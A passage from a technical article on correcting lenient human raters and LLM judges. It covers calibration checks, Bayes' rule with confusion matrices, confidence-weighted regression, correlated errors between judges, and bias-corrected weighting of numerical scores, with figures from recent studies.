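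Recalibrating on such verdicts can also make a good model's calibration worse. Hanada and Futami trained classifiers on four public datasets, simulated two to four error-prone annotators, and tried three recalibration methods. Treating the annotators' labels as the truth raised the average ECE in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method. On the HMDA mortgage data, one method raised it from 6.4 to 11.4 points. When they first corrected the labels for the annotators' estimated error rates, the same method reduced the ECE to 0.8 points.

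Hanada and Futami then used image labels from human annotators. Recalibrating to the average of those labels reduced the ECE from 2.8 to 0.5 points against the same annotators' labels. It increased the ECE against the reference labels, so anyone who checked only against the annotators' labels would have chosen the worse model.

*LWCal* (2026) instead gives less weight to labels that the model's score contradicts. If the model has already learned the human judges' leniency, this method might discount correct rejections.

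### Recovering the true probability

Anyone who knows the rater's two pass rates can invert the formula:

*p* = (*q* − 0.40) / 0.55

A reported 56.5% becomes 30%. Because *q* always rises with *p*, this kind of leniency does not change how the model ranks the answers, but it changes which ones pass a fixed cutoff. A system that approves everything above a reported 50% will approve answers with a true probability as low as 18%. To approve only answers that are more likely good than bad, it would need a cutoff of 67.5%.

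The inversion gives wrong probabilities when leniency varies between items, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that error rates often do depend on the item. Suppose the rater passes 95% of good answers, 20% of bad short answers and 60% of bad long ones, with an average of 40% for bad answers. For answers with a true probability of 30%, the model reports 42.5% if they are short and 70.5% if they are long. Inverting with the average rate gives 4.5% and 55.5% instead of 30% for both. The ranking can also be wrong. The model reports 63.5% for a long answer with a true probability of 10%, but only 57.5% for a short answer with a true probability of 50%.

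A rater can be more lenient toward some items than others without changing the ranking. Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved if the rater's rates of false approval and false rejection depend only on how likely an item is to be good, both rates are highest for borderline items, and the false approval rate minus the false rejection rate never falls as items become more likely to be good. Leniency toward long answers breaks the first condition, because two answers that are equally likely to be good can then have different error rates.

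Errors in the estimated pass rates also matter. With an expert sample of only 100 answers, the estimated false-approval rate could easily be 25% or 55%. The inversion would then put the 30% answer at 45% or 4%.

Under the formula, *q* never falls below 40%, so the lowest probability that the model reports should equal the false-approval rate and could be used to estimate it. However, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) warns that one poor estimate can cause a large error in the rates when a method relies on the model's estimates at individual points.

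Dividing by 0.55 also multiplies any error in *q* by 1.8. For a rater who passes 95% of good answers and 85% of bad ones, the multiplier would be 10. Such a rater's verdicts contain so little information that correcting them this way is rarely worthwhile.

### How examples can make an LLM judge lenient

People usually set up an LLM judge with written instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. Those examples can make the judge lenient too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, on accepting or rejecting answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. The prompt contained four examples with verdicts, and the researchers varied how many were acceptances.

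The judge graded the same 200 answers from each of two datasets every time, so only the examples could change its verdicts. Two people also graded the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a different LLM settled their disagreements.

| Acceptances among the four examples | NExT-QA: judge's acceptance rate | Wrong acceptances / wrong rejections | MSVD-QA: judge's acceptance rate | Wrong acceptances / wrong rejections |
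|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

With three acceptances among the examples, the judge accepted 29.5 points more than the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 points more on the other. Three rejections had no matching effect. The total number of errors would not have revealed the problem, because on NExT-QA the judge made 73 errors with the acceptance-heavy examples, compared with 82 and 69 with the two balanced sets.

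Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward acceptance, so extra acceptances pushed it further while extra rejections only offset the lean. The table does not clearly support this, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. The researchers did not record the judge's underlying probabilities, which would have tested the idea directly.

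The inflation is large, but the evidence that it works in only one direction is weak. That evidence comes from one judge and one set of examples for each skew, and the acceptance-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. Nobody has tested a prompt with four rejections in this setup. Balancing the examples is an easy precaution either way, but it does not make the judge accurate. With balanced examples, the judge still disagreed with the human consensus on 30% to 41% of answers.

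### Are LLM judges more lenient than people?

Whether a model's calibration can be trusted depends on the task. Judges that check whether work is correct or complete often pass work that they should fail. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), LLMs checked feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high school students. They recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which makes them far more lenient than the rater in the running example. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task.

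Essay scoring shows the opposite tendency. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, eleven judges scored 23 to 189 points below the human reference, and one scored 30 points above it. All 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation would not have distinguished the generous judge from the harsh ones.

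The human scores came from online essay-correction platforms, with one score per essay, and may have been lenient. The 219-point spread among the judges would be the same either way. The evidence of severity is stronger for four sets of English essays that two trained raters had scored independently. All 11 judges tested on those essays scored them lower than the raters did, by averages of 12% to 31% of the scale, while the two raters differed from each other by only about 1%.

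Severity also changed between versions of a model.

| Change of version | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen average scores fall by 133 points with no change in its students' writing. Newer versions were not consistently stricter or more lenient, so an audit of one version is of little use for predicting how strictly the next will score.

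A small average difference can hide large errors in both directions. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. At every university, each model's average mark was 0.8 to 4.2 points out of 100 below the human average. But the models' combined marks were 11.6 points too high for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for work that people had marked 70 or above.

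Those two figures probably overstate the models' faults. Human marks contain errors, so the lowest-marked assignments include some that the markers underrated. A well-calibrated model with imperfect evidence should also keep its marks closer to the average than the true marks are. Sunkavalli tested for the effect of human error by sorting the English essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still favored weak essays over strong ones in two of the four sets, but showed no such pattern in the third and the reverse in the fourth.

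Corsi and colleagues also tried to correct Claude's marks. Adding 3.9 points to every mark reduced the average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to match the spread of the human ones raised the error to 7.6 points, because it enlarged Claude's mistakes on individual assignments as well as the real differences between assignments.

In content moderation, a lenient judge lets hateful comments pass. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine LLMs with human annotators on 70 social media comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median annotator. The paper calls this low severity because its scale measures reluctance to flag. The annotators may have been too lenient, the models too strict, or both.

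The models' strictness also varied with the question and with the group a comment was about. After adjusting for each model's overall strictness, the models were more inclined to call a comment hate speech but generally less inclined to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. In a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine were especially inclined to flag comments about Muslims, and most were less inclined to flag comments about gay people. A single correction for each model would not remove these differences.

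### Checks before using a model to correct people

The labels for a calibration check should come from experts or later outcomes, not from the raters whose leniency is in question. They should be separate from any labels that analysts used to repair the model. A hundred labels per bin give a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a model that reports 56.5% when the true rate is 30%, but not one that is off by 3 points.

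Analysts should compare stated and observed frequencies across the whole range, and do so separately for groups where leniency might differ, such as long and short answers or work near a pass mark. The undergraduate marking models might have passed a check of only their average marks.

The sample should also include the kinds of judgment that the model will correct. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 LLM judges with human raters on 1,600 news summaries. It classed a judgment as hard when ratings were far from what a rater model predicted. Human and LLM estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but the rank correlation between their measures of hardness was only 0.09. Factual consistency was harder for the LLMs, and coherence was harder for people. A model could therefore be useful for checking people's coherence ratings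 but poor for checking their consistency ratings.

Irrelevant changes to the prompt should not move the model's verdicts much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from the stronger MiniMax models. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the judges' order of severity stayed roughly the same in Portuguese but changed much more in English. Analysts can test for these effects by rescoring the same items with the answers in reverse order, reworded instructions, and several balanced sets of examples.

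Each new version of a model needs its own calibration check. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the 19-point change required about 100 essays.

Finally, analysts should test the decisions that the corrected scale would produce. Judged against the human reference with a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM essays, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. Correcting its average severity with 100 human-scored essays cut the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

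## Combining a pass-or-fail verdict with a model's probability

Suppose a model that has passed those checks gives an answer a 30% chance of being good, and the lenient rater then passes the answer. Bayes' rule combines the two judgments and accounts for the rater's leniency. It needs only the model's probability and the rater's pass rates for good and bad answers. However, this calculation assumes that the rater's verdict and the model's probability are independent given whether the answer is good, and that assumption often fails.

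### The rule

Let *p* be the model's probability that an answer is good. If the model is calibrated, a share *p* of the answers at that level are good, and the rater passes 95% of them. The other 1 − *p* are bad, and the rater passes 40% of them. Among the answers that the rater passes, the ratio of good to bad is therefore

(0.95 × *p*) / (0.40 × (1 − *p*)) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × 0.95 / 0.40

The first factor on the right is the model's odds that the answer is good, and the second is the likelihood ratio of a pass. In general,

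new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio of the verdict

The ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, for a pass and 0.05/0.60, or 1/12, for a rejection. The 60% share of good answers is not a separate factor, because a calibrated model's probability already reflects it.

The table compares the rule with a simple average that counts a pass as 100% and a rejection as 0%.

| Model's probability | Bayes' rule, after a pass | Average, after a pass | Bayes' rule, after a rejection | Average, after a rejection |
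|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 55% | 1% | 5% |
| 30% | 50% | 65% | 3% | 15% |
| 70% | 85% | 85% | 16% | 35% |
| 90% | 96% | 95% | 43% | 45% |

A lenient rater's rejection is much stronger evidence than a pass. This rater passes many bad answers but rarely rejects a good one, so it takes about three independent passes to cancel one rejection. For a severe rater, a pass would be the stronger evidence.

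Averaging ignores this asymmetry. It also never reverses the rater's verdict, because the average is at least 50% after any pass and at most 50% after any rejection. Bayes' rule reverses a pass if the model's probability is below 30%, and a rejection if it is above 92%. Over all 1,000 answers, the averages imply that 66.5% are good, halfway between the 73% that the rater passed and the 60% that are actually good.

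Bayes' rule can improve the probabilities without making more decisions correct. The discriminating model's two levels, 90% and 30%, are both just inside the range where the rater's verdict determines whether the combined probability is above 50%. With a cutoff of 50%, the combination therefore makes the same decisions as the rater and is right 81% of the time. Its probabilities are much better, with a Brier score of 0.110, compared with 0.150 for the model and 0.152 for the rater after correction. Approving only answers with a combined probability above 90% yields about 448 answers, of which 20 are bad. The rater's 730 approvals include 160 bad answers, and the model's top 500 include 50.

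### Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers's tests on images

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, applied the rule to any number of classes. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate the person's confusion matrix from items with known labels.
2. Calibrate the model on the same items by temperature scaling.
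3. For each new item, multiply the model's probability for each class by the chance that the person would give this label to an item of that class. Then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

In one example, a person labeled a picture of a bear as a dog. The network gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%, and combining this with the person's label still favored "bear", at 74%.

The researchers used two sets of images that online workers had labeled. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 images in ten classes. ImageNet-16H has 16 classes and four levels of added noise. They drew one human label at random for each image.

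| Images | Network | Human error | Network error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | DenseNet-BC | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, least noise | VGG-19 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet-16H, most noise | VGG-19 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

Combining human labels with a network's probabilities improved on the human labels alone, even when the network's error rate was more than twice the humans'. On CIFAR-10H, the improvement required the network's probabilities. When Kerrigan and colleagues kept only the network's top choice and used a confusion matrix for the network as well as for the humans, the combination did no better than the more accurate of the two.

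Kerrigan and colleagues report that ten labeled images can be enough to estimate the parameters. Ten images alone are too few to estimate a table of 100 error rates, so the method starts from a prior, an initial assumption that it then updates with the data. It assumes that the person is equally accurate on every class, and bases that accuracy on the network's accuracy on its training data.

Assuming the same accuracy on good and bad answers is a poor starting point for a lenient rater, who judges 95% of good answers correctly but only 60% of bad ones. If the method assumed 81% for both, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and would raise a 30% answer to 65%, the same error that results from averaging. Ten random answers from the running example would include about four bad ones, too few to correct the assumption, so the ten-label result is unlikely to hold for lenient raters.

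The researchers also tested a version that needs no true labels. It extends the Dawid-Skene model by fitting a calibration temperature for the network instead of a confusion matrix. It outperformed both judges on these images but needed more human labels. Like the original model, it would presumably overestimate the judges' accuracy when they make the same errors.

### When the combination is right

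Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how useful they are when combined with human judgments. Kerrigan and colleagues showed this by changing a network's temperature, which altered its confidence but not its top choices. The combination's error rate approached the network's own when the network was overconfident, and the human error rate when it was underconfident. The combination made fewer errors with the calibrated network than in either of these cases.

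The overconfident model from the previous section, which reports 97% and 20% when the true probabilities are 90% and 30%, has the same effect. If the rater rejects an answer that this model puts at 97%, the rule gives a 73% chance that the answer is good, but the correct figure is 43%. The combination now follows the model in every disagreement, so its accuracy falls from 81% to 80%, the same as the model alone.

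A theorem in the paper is meant to describe when the combination succeeds. It multiplies the model's odds for the true class by the person's odds, *x* / (1 − *x*), where *x* is the chance that the person gives this label to an item of the true class. According to the theorem, the combination is right at least as often as this product is 1 or more.

This does not hold for lenient raters. When the rater passes a good answer, *x* is 0.95 and the person's odds are 19, so the theorem implies that the combination will accept the answer even if the model's probability is only 10%. The combined probability is actually 21%, so the combination rejects the answer. In the running example, the theorem implies an accuracy of 92%, but the actual accuracy is 81%. The proof assumes that the rater is no more likely to pass a bad answer than to reject a good one, but here those chances are 40% and 5%.

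A stronger inequality in the paper's appendix avoids the problem. For pass-or-fail judgments, it implies that the combination is right when

model's odds for the true class × verdict's likelihood ratio in favor of that class > 1

When the rater passes an answer, the model must therefore give at least a 30% chance that it is good if it is good, and at least a 70% chance that it is bad if it is bad.

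### Confidence-weighted regression

Raters can often say how sure they are. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used logistic regression to include this information. For a choice between two options, their model is

log-odds of the first option = *β*₀ + *β*ₕ*x*ₕ + *β*ₘ*x*ₘ

Here *x*ₕ is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second, and *x*ₘ is the model's confidence, signed the same way. The program fits the three weights to cases with known answers. A judge whose confidence predicts their accuracy well gets a large weight.

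They tested the method on 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was real, and GPT-4 had altered the results in the other. Each of 171 experts judged three pairs, and three Llama 2 models judged all 100. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding a human judgment improved all seven possible teams of models. The regression also beat an earlier Bayesian model that explicitly estimated the correlation between human and machine, and it ran in seconds, while the Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days.

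Leniency could not arise in this test, because the order of the two abstracts was arbitrary. But the intercept *β*₀ can represent it. If *x*ₕ is 1 for a pass and −1 for a rejection, and *x*ₘ is the log-odds of the model's probability, then Bayes' rule for the running example is the regression

log-odds that the answer is good = −0.81 + 1.68*x*ₕ + *x*ₘ

A pass adds 0.87 and a rejection subtracts 2.49. The negative intercept corrects for leniency. If raters gave graded confidence, a fixed intercept would also count against answers they were almost undecided about, so it would be safer to use separate weights for confident passes and confident rejections.

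Another advantage of regression over the confusion matrix is that it estimates the weights together, so if the rater and the model largely provide the same information, their combined weight shrinks. This requires cases that have the rater's verdict, the model's probability and the true answer. Kerrigan and colleagues found that full logistic regression sometimes had slightly lower error rates than their rule, but needed far more labels. However, their tasks had 10 or 16 classes, and a pass-or-fail regression has only three weights.

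### Which answers to send to the rater

Human verdicts cost money, and many of them cannot change the decision. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Take Expert Advice Judiciously*, ask for a human label only when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the price of the label. They then combine the label with the model's probability by Bayes' rule. *PLACO* (2026) extends the approach to teams. It predicts each team member's label from that person's confusion matrix and the model's probabilities, then pays for real labels from only some members.

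Gupta and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty by the probability of its top choice, so they treat answers that the model rates at 20% and 80% alike. With a 50% cutoff, though, a lenient rater's verdict can change the decision only for the 80% answer. A rejection lowers that answer to 25%, while a pass raises the 20% answer only to 37%. A lenient rater's time is best spent on answers that the model moderately favors, where a rejection can catch a mistake.

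### When the rater and the model miss the same flaws

The simplest case of shared error is a model trained on the rater's verdicts, which assigns 56.5% to answers with a true probability of 30%. If the rater passes one of these answers, Bayes' rule gives 76% instead of 50%, because the rater's leniency affects both the model's probability and the verdict.

The rule can also fail when the model is perfectly calibrated and the rater's confusion matrix is correct. Of the 500 answers that the discriminating model rates 90% likely to be good, 50 are bad. Suppose the rater passes 45 of these 50 because their flaws are subtle. If the rater also passes 115 of the other 350 bad answers, the total is 160 of 400, which is the usual 40%.

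| Model's probability | Verdict | Bayes' rule | True share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Pass | 96% | 90% |
| 90% | Reject | 43% | 82% |
| 30% | Pass | 50% | 55% |
| 30% | Reject | 3% | 3% |

A pass now barely raises the model's 90% probability that an answer is good. The rule makes a larger error with rejections. The rater rejects few of the bad answers in this group, so an answer it rejects is still 82% likely to be good, yet the rule would discard it.

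Analysts can detect the problem by having experts judge a sample of answers and then splitting the bad ones by the model's probability. In this example, the rater passes 90% of the bad answers to which the model gives a high probability and 33% of the other bad answers. But a random sample of 100 answers would include only about five bad answers with a high probability, so the experts should judge extra answers from the high-probability group. With enough of these, analysts can count how often answers with each combination of verdict and probability are good, without assuming independence.

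In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyze the extreme case where the person and the model see the same evidence and the model already makes perfect use of it. The person's verdict then adds nothing new, so a model probability of 30% should stay at 30%. Bayes' rule with a confusion matrix still moves it to 50% or 3%, depending on the verdict, because it counts the same evidence twice. They prove that this double counting occurs whenever the person's verdicts are informative at all.

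One test of the effect used skin-lesion images, with other classifiers simulating the people. When the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated image model produced the best combination. When the person also used the image, or used only the image, a less calibrated version of the model did better. Its underconfidence may have offset some of the double counting.

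Biased verdicts barely changed the predicted pattern, which held in 55 of 56 comparisons. Nalisnick and colleagues replaced 20% or 40% of the simulated person's labels with one fixed diagnosis, and in other runs replaced 10% to 30% with random wrong ones. A steady bias, such as uniform leniency, does less harm than shared evidence because the confusion matrix can account for it. However, the people were simulated, and their bias did not depend on the case.

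The 2021 image tests show signs of the same problem. Kerrigan and colleagues judged the dependence between people and networks to be fairly weak, but it grew with the noise. They measured how much the person's label still revealed about the network's label once the true class was known. For VGG-19, this rose from 0.12 with the least noise to 0.31 with the most. With the least noise, the combination's expected calibration error was 4.0 points, compared with the network's 7.2. With the most noise, the combination was still slightly more accurate than the network, but its calibration error was 8.5 points, compared with the network's 7.3.

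### Newer models and harder tasks

Recent tests on language tasks found smaller gains than the image tests. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. Choosing between the two answers by their calibrated confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

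Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which people and AI both make mistakes, such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

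The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A person therefore adds more new information than another model does, but much less than the independence assumption implies. Always choosing the correct answer when the person and the model disagreed would have given 78.0% accuracy. Across 260 setups for choosing between the two answers, the best rule for each setup averaged 0.3 points below the better single judge. Logistic regression on both confidences did not consistently beat picking the more confident answer.

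Neither study multiplied the evidence as Bayes' rule does, so they do not test the rule directly. But they show that a calibrated model may separate right answers from wrong ones too weakly for any combination to help much.

Showing raters the model's answers may make their errors overlap more with the model's. In Shi and colleagues' data, people working alone were right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while people who saw Sonnet's three leading answers with reasons were right on 21%. The researchers did not establish that people were assigned to the conditions at random, so the comparison does not prove cause. It is still a good reason to record the rater's verdict before showing the model's, and to estimate the confusion matrix under the same conditions the rater will work under.

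Raters who see the model's answer may combine it with their own judgment and, like the formula, wrongly treat the two as independent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who makes this mistake with an AI's advice. If the AI's information overlaps only a little with the person's, the advice helps. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse. With high overlap, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with advice.

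### Two raters with a shared blind spot

A second rater may make the same mistake as the first. Suppose two raters with the usual pass rates both pass an answer that the model gives a 30% chance of being good. If their errors are independent, they both pass 90% of good answers and 16% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is then 5.6, which raises the probability that the answer is good to 71%.

If the raters' errors on bad answers have a correlation *r*, the chance that both pass a bad answer is

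0.40² + *r* × 0.40 × 0.60

The table keeps their errors on good answers independent, and their errors independent of the model's.

| Correlation on bad answers | Both pass a bad answer | Correct probability after two passes | Probability if the rule assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 64% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 58% | 71% |
| 1 | 40% | 49% | 71% |

One pass brings the probability to 50%. If the raters miss exactly the same errors, a second rater's pass adds no information, and treating the raters as independent overstates the probability by 22 points.

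The formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives a rough correction. At a correlation of 0.5, two raters count as 1.33 independent ones. Raising the likelihood ratio of a single pass to the power 1.33 gives 3.2, and the combined probability becomes 58%, which matches the exact calculation.

Double counting becomes much worse in large panels. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they erred independently, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million items. In the simulation, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 items with a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

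### When one confusion matrix does not fit

When a rater is more lenient with some kinds of answers than others, a pass is stronger evidence for some answers than for others. In the earlier example, the rater passes 20% of bad short answers and 60% of bad long ones. A single confusion matrix uses the 40% average, so if the model gives an answer a 30% chance of being good, a pass raises that to 50% whatever the answer's length. The correct figures are 67% for a short answer and 40% for a long one.

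If a rater's leniency depends on answer length, using separate confusion matrices for short and long answers solves the problem. Gupta and colleagues estimate the calibration and the human confusion matrix separately for each group of images. However, the groups have to match whatever makes the rater lenient, and each group needs its own expert labels.

An expert sample of unusually easy items causes a similar error. If the flaws are obvious, the rater might pass only 10% of the bad answers in the sample. The likelihood ratio of a pass would then appear to be 9.5, and a pass would raise an answer's probability from 30% to 80% instead of 50%. The probability after a rejection would hardly be affected, at 2.3% instead of 3.4%. Planted flaws carry the same risk.

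The effect of a rejection depends on a different number, the share of good answers that the rater rejects, which is small and hard to measure. If the true share is 5%, a sample with 60 good answers would include about three wrong rejections. At that rate, a rejection should lower the probability that an answer is good from 70% to 16%. If the share were mistakenly estimated at 2%, the probability would fall to 7%, and at 10% it would fall to 28%.

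There is also about a 5% chance that the rater rejects none of the 60 good answers. The estimated rate would then be zero, and the rule would treat every rejection as proof that an answer is bad, even if the model gave that answer a 99% chance of being good. A prior prevents this by adding a few imaginary cases to each count. The prior should allow different error rates on good and bad answers, so that it does not rule out leniency.

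## Combining two numerical scores

Many raters give scores instead of verdicts, and a lenient rater's scores are too high. Suppose a rater and a model mark the same essays out of 100. Compared with the reference standard, the rater's marks are 8 points too high on average, and their errors vary around that average with a standard deviation (SD) of 6 points. The model's marks are right on average, with an error SD of 8 points. If the two judges' errors are independent, the best weighted average subtracts 8 points from the rater's marks and then gives them more weight than the model's, because the rater's random error is smaller.

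### Subtract, then weight

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between a score and the true score. It equals the square of the offset (the average error) plus the variance of the errors. The rater's MSE is 8² + 6² = 100, and the model's is 8² = 64.

Subtracting the offset cuts the rater's MSE to 36. If the corrected score then gets weight *w* and the model's score gets 1 − *w*, the combination has an error variance of

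*w*²*σ*ₕ² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*ₘ²

where *σ*ₕ and *σ*ₘ are the SDs of the rater's and the model's errors. This is smallest when *wσ*ₕ² = (1 − *w*)*σ*ₘ², so each judge's weight is proportional to the inverse of that judge's error variance:

*w* = *σ*ₘ² / (*σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₘ²) = 64 / (36 + 64) = 0.64

If the rater gives an essay 74 and the model gives it 60, the combined score is 0.64 × 66 + 0.36 × 60 = 63.8. The plain average of the two marks is 67.

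| Score | Remaining offset | Error variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater, uncorrected | 8 | 36 | 100 |
| Model | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Plain average, uncorrected | 4 | 25 | 41 |
| 64/36 average, uncorrected | 5.1 | 23 | 49 |
| Rater, corrected | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Plain average, corrected | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 64/36 average, corrected | 0 | 23 | 23 |

Subtracting the leniency gives most of the improvement, cutting the plain average's error from 41 to 25. Better weights then cut it by only 2 more. Weighting without subtracting is worse than a plain average, because the formula gives the rater more weight for being consistent and so keeps more of the leniency. Satopää and colleagues also remove bias before combining human forecasts.

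### When the errors are correlated

A fluent but empty essay might impress both the rater and the model. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower MSE than either set alone. For errors with a correlation *ρ*, the best weight on the first judge is

*w* = (*σ*ₘ² − *ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₘ) / (*σ*ₕ² + *σ*ₘ² − 2*ρσ*ₕ*σ*ₘ)

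The table applies this to the essay example after subtracting the rater's offset.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the rater | MSE with the best weights | MSE with 64/36 weights | MSE of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 23.0 | 23.0 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 68% | 28.4 | 28.6 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 33.2 | 34.1 | 37 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 36.0 | 39.6 | 43 |

Correlated errors reduce what the model can add, and no choice of weights can make up for the loss. At a correlation of 0.5, a plain average is already slightly worse than the corrected rater alone. At 0.75, the model adds nothing. Above that, the formula gives the model a negative weight, which moves the combined score away from the model's. Few analysts will have an estimate of the correlation precise enough to justify using a negative weight.

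### What a small expert sample costs

To estimate the 8-point offset, analysts usually have experts mark *n* of the essays and then take the average gap between the rater's marks and the experts'. If the experts' marks are the reference standard, this estimate has a variance of 36/*n*. With 10 essays, its standard error is 1.9 points, and the MSE of the weighted average rises from 23.0 to 24.5. With only one essay, the expected MSE is about 38, still lower than that of the uncorrected plain average.

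That works because 8 points is a large offset for a rater with an SD of 6. Subtracting an offset of 2 points improves the rater's scores only if experts have marked more than nine essays. With exactly nine, the correction removes a squared offset of 4 but adds the variance of the estimate, which is also 4.

A wrong estimate also shifts every score in the same direction. With 10 expert-marked essays, the estimated offset has about a one-in-nine chance of being wrong by more than 3 points. Every combined mark would then be off by about 2 points or more, and averaging over a class would not reduce this error.

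If the model is right on average, the rater's offset can be estimated without experts by averaging the gap between the rater's marks and the model's. Over 1,000 essays, this average would have a standard error of only 0.3 points. But LLM judges often mark essays more severely than people do, in which case the estimate would include the model's severity as well as the rater's leniency.

Estimating the weights is harder than estimating the offset. With 10 expert-marked essays and independent errors, the estimated weight on the rater would fall between 36% and 85% about 90% of the time. The MSE is 31 at the low end of that range and 27 at the high end, compared with 25 for equal weights. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), Bates and Granger's optimal weights for combining forecasts perform poorly in practice, and simple combinations repeatedly beat sophisticated ones. Error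 in the estimated weights is one common explanation.

A shortage of known outcomes can also make it hard to choose a model. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that combined human and machine forecasts on 398 questions. For the first several months, too few questions had been resolved to show which machine models were reliable, and simple models tended to do better than complex ones. The combined system still produced more accurate forecasts than a human-only baseline.

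### When the offset is not constant

A single offset is often wrong, most obviously when some raters are more lenient than others. Suppose half the essays go to a rater who is 2 points too high and half to one who is 14 points too high. The average offset is still 8, but subtracting it leaves the first rater 6 points too low and the second 6 points too high. The MSE of the 64/36 average rises from 23 to 38. Each rater needs a separate offset, which requires either expert marks on some of the essays each rater scored or enough essays scored by more than one rater to link the raters.

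Leniency can also depend on the quality of the work. Consider a rater who compresses the scale:

rater's mark = 32 + 0.6 × true mark + random error

This rater scores an essay 16 points too high when its true mark is 40, 8 points too high when it is 60, and correctly when it is 80. Subtracting 8 from every score still leaves the essay at 40 scored 8 points too high, and it makes the score for the essay at 80 8 points too low.

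Subtracting 32 and dividing by 0.6 removes the average error at every level, but it also raises the SD of the random error from 6 to 10. The correction can therefore make the scores worse overall, as happened when Corsi and colleagues stretched Claude's marks for undergraduate work.

Regression avoids having to choose between these corrections. On a set of items with expert scores, the analyst fits

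true score = *a* + *b* × rater's score + *c* × model's score

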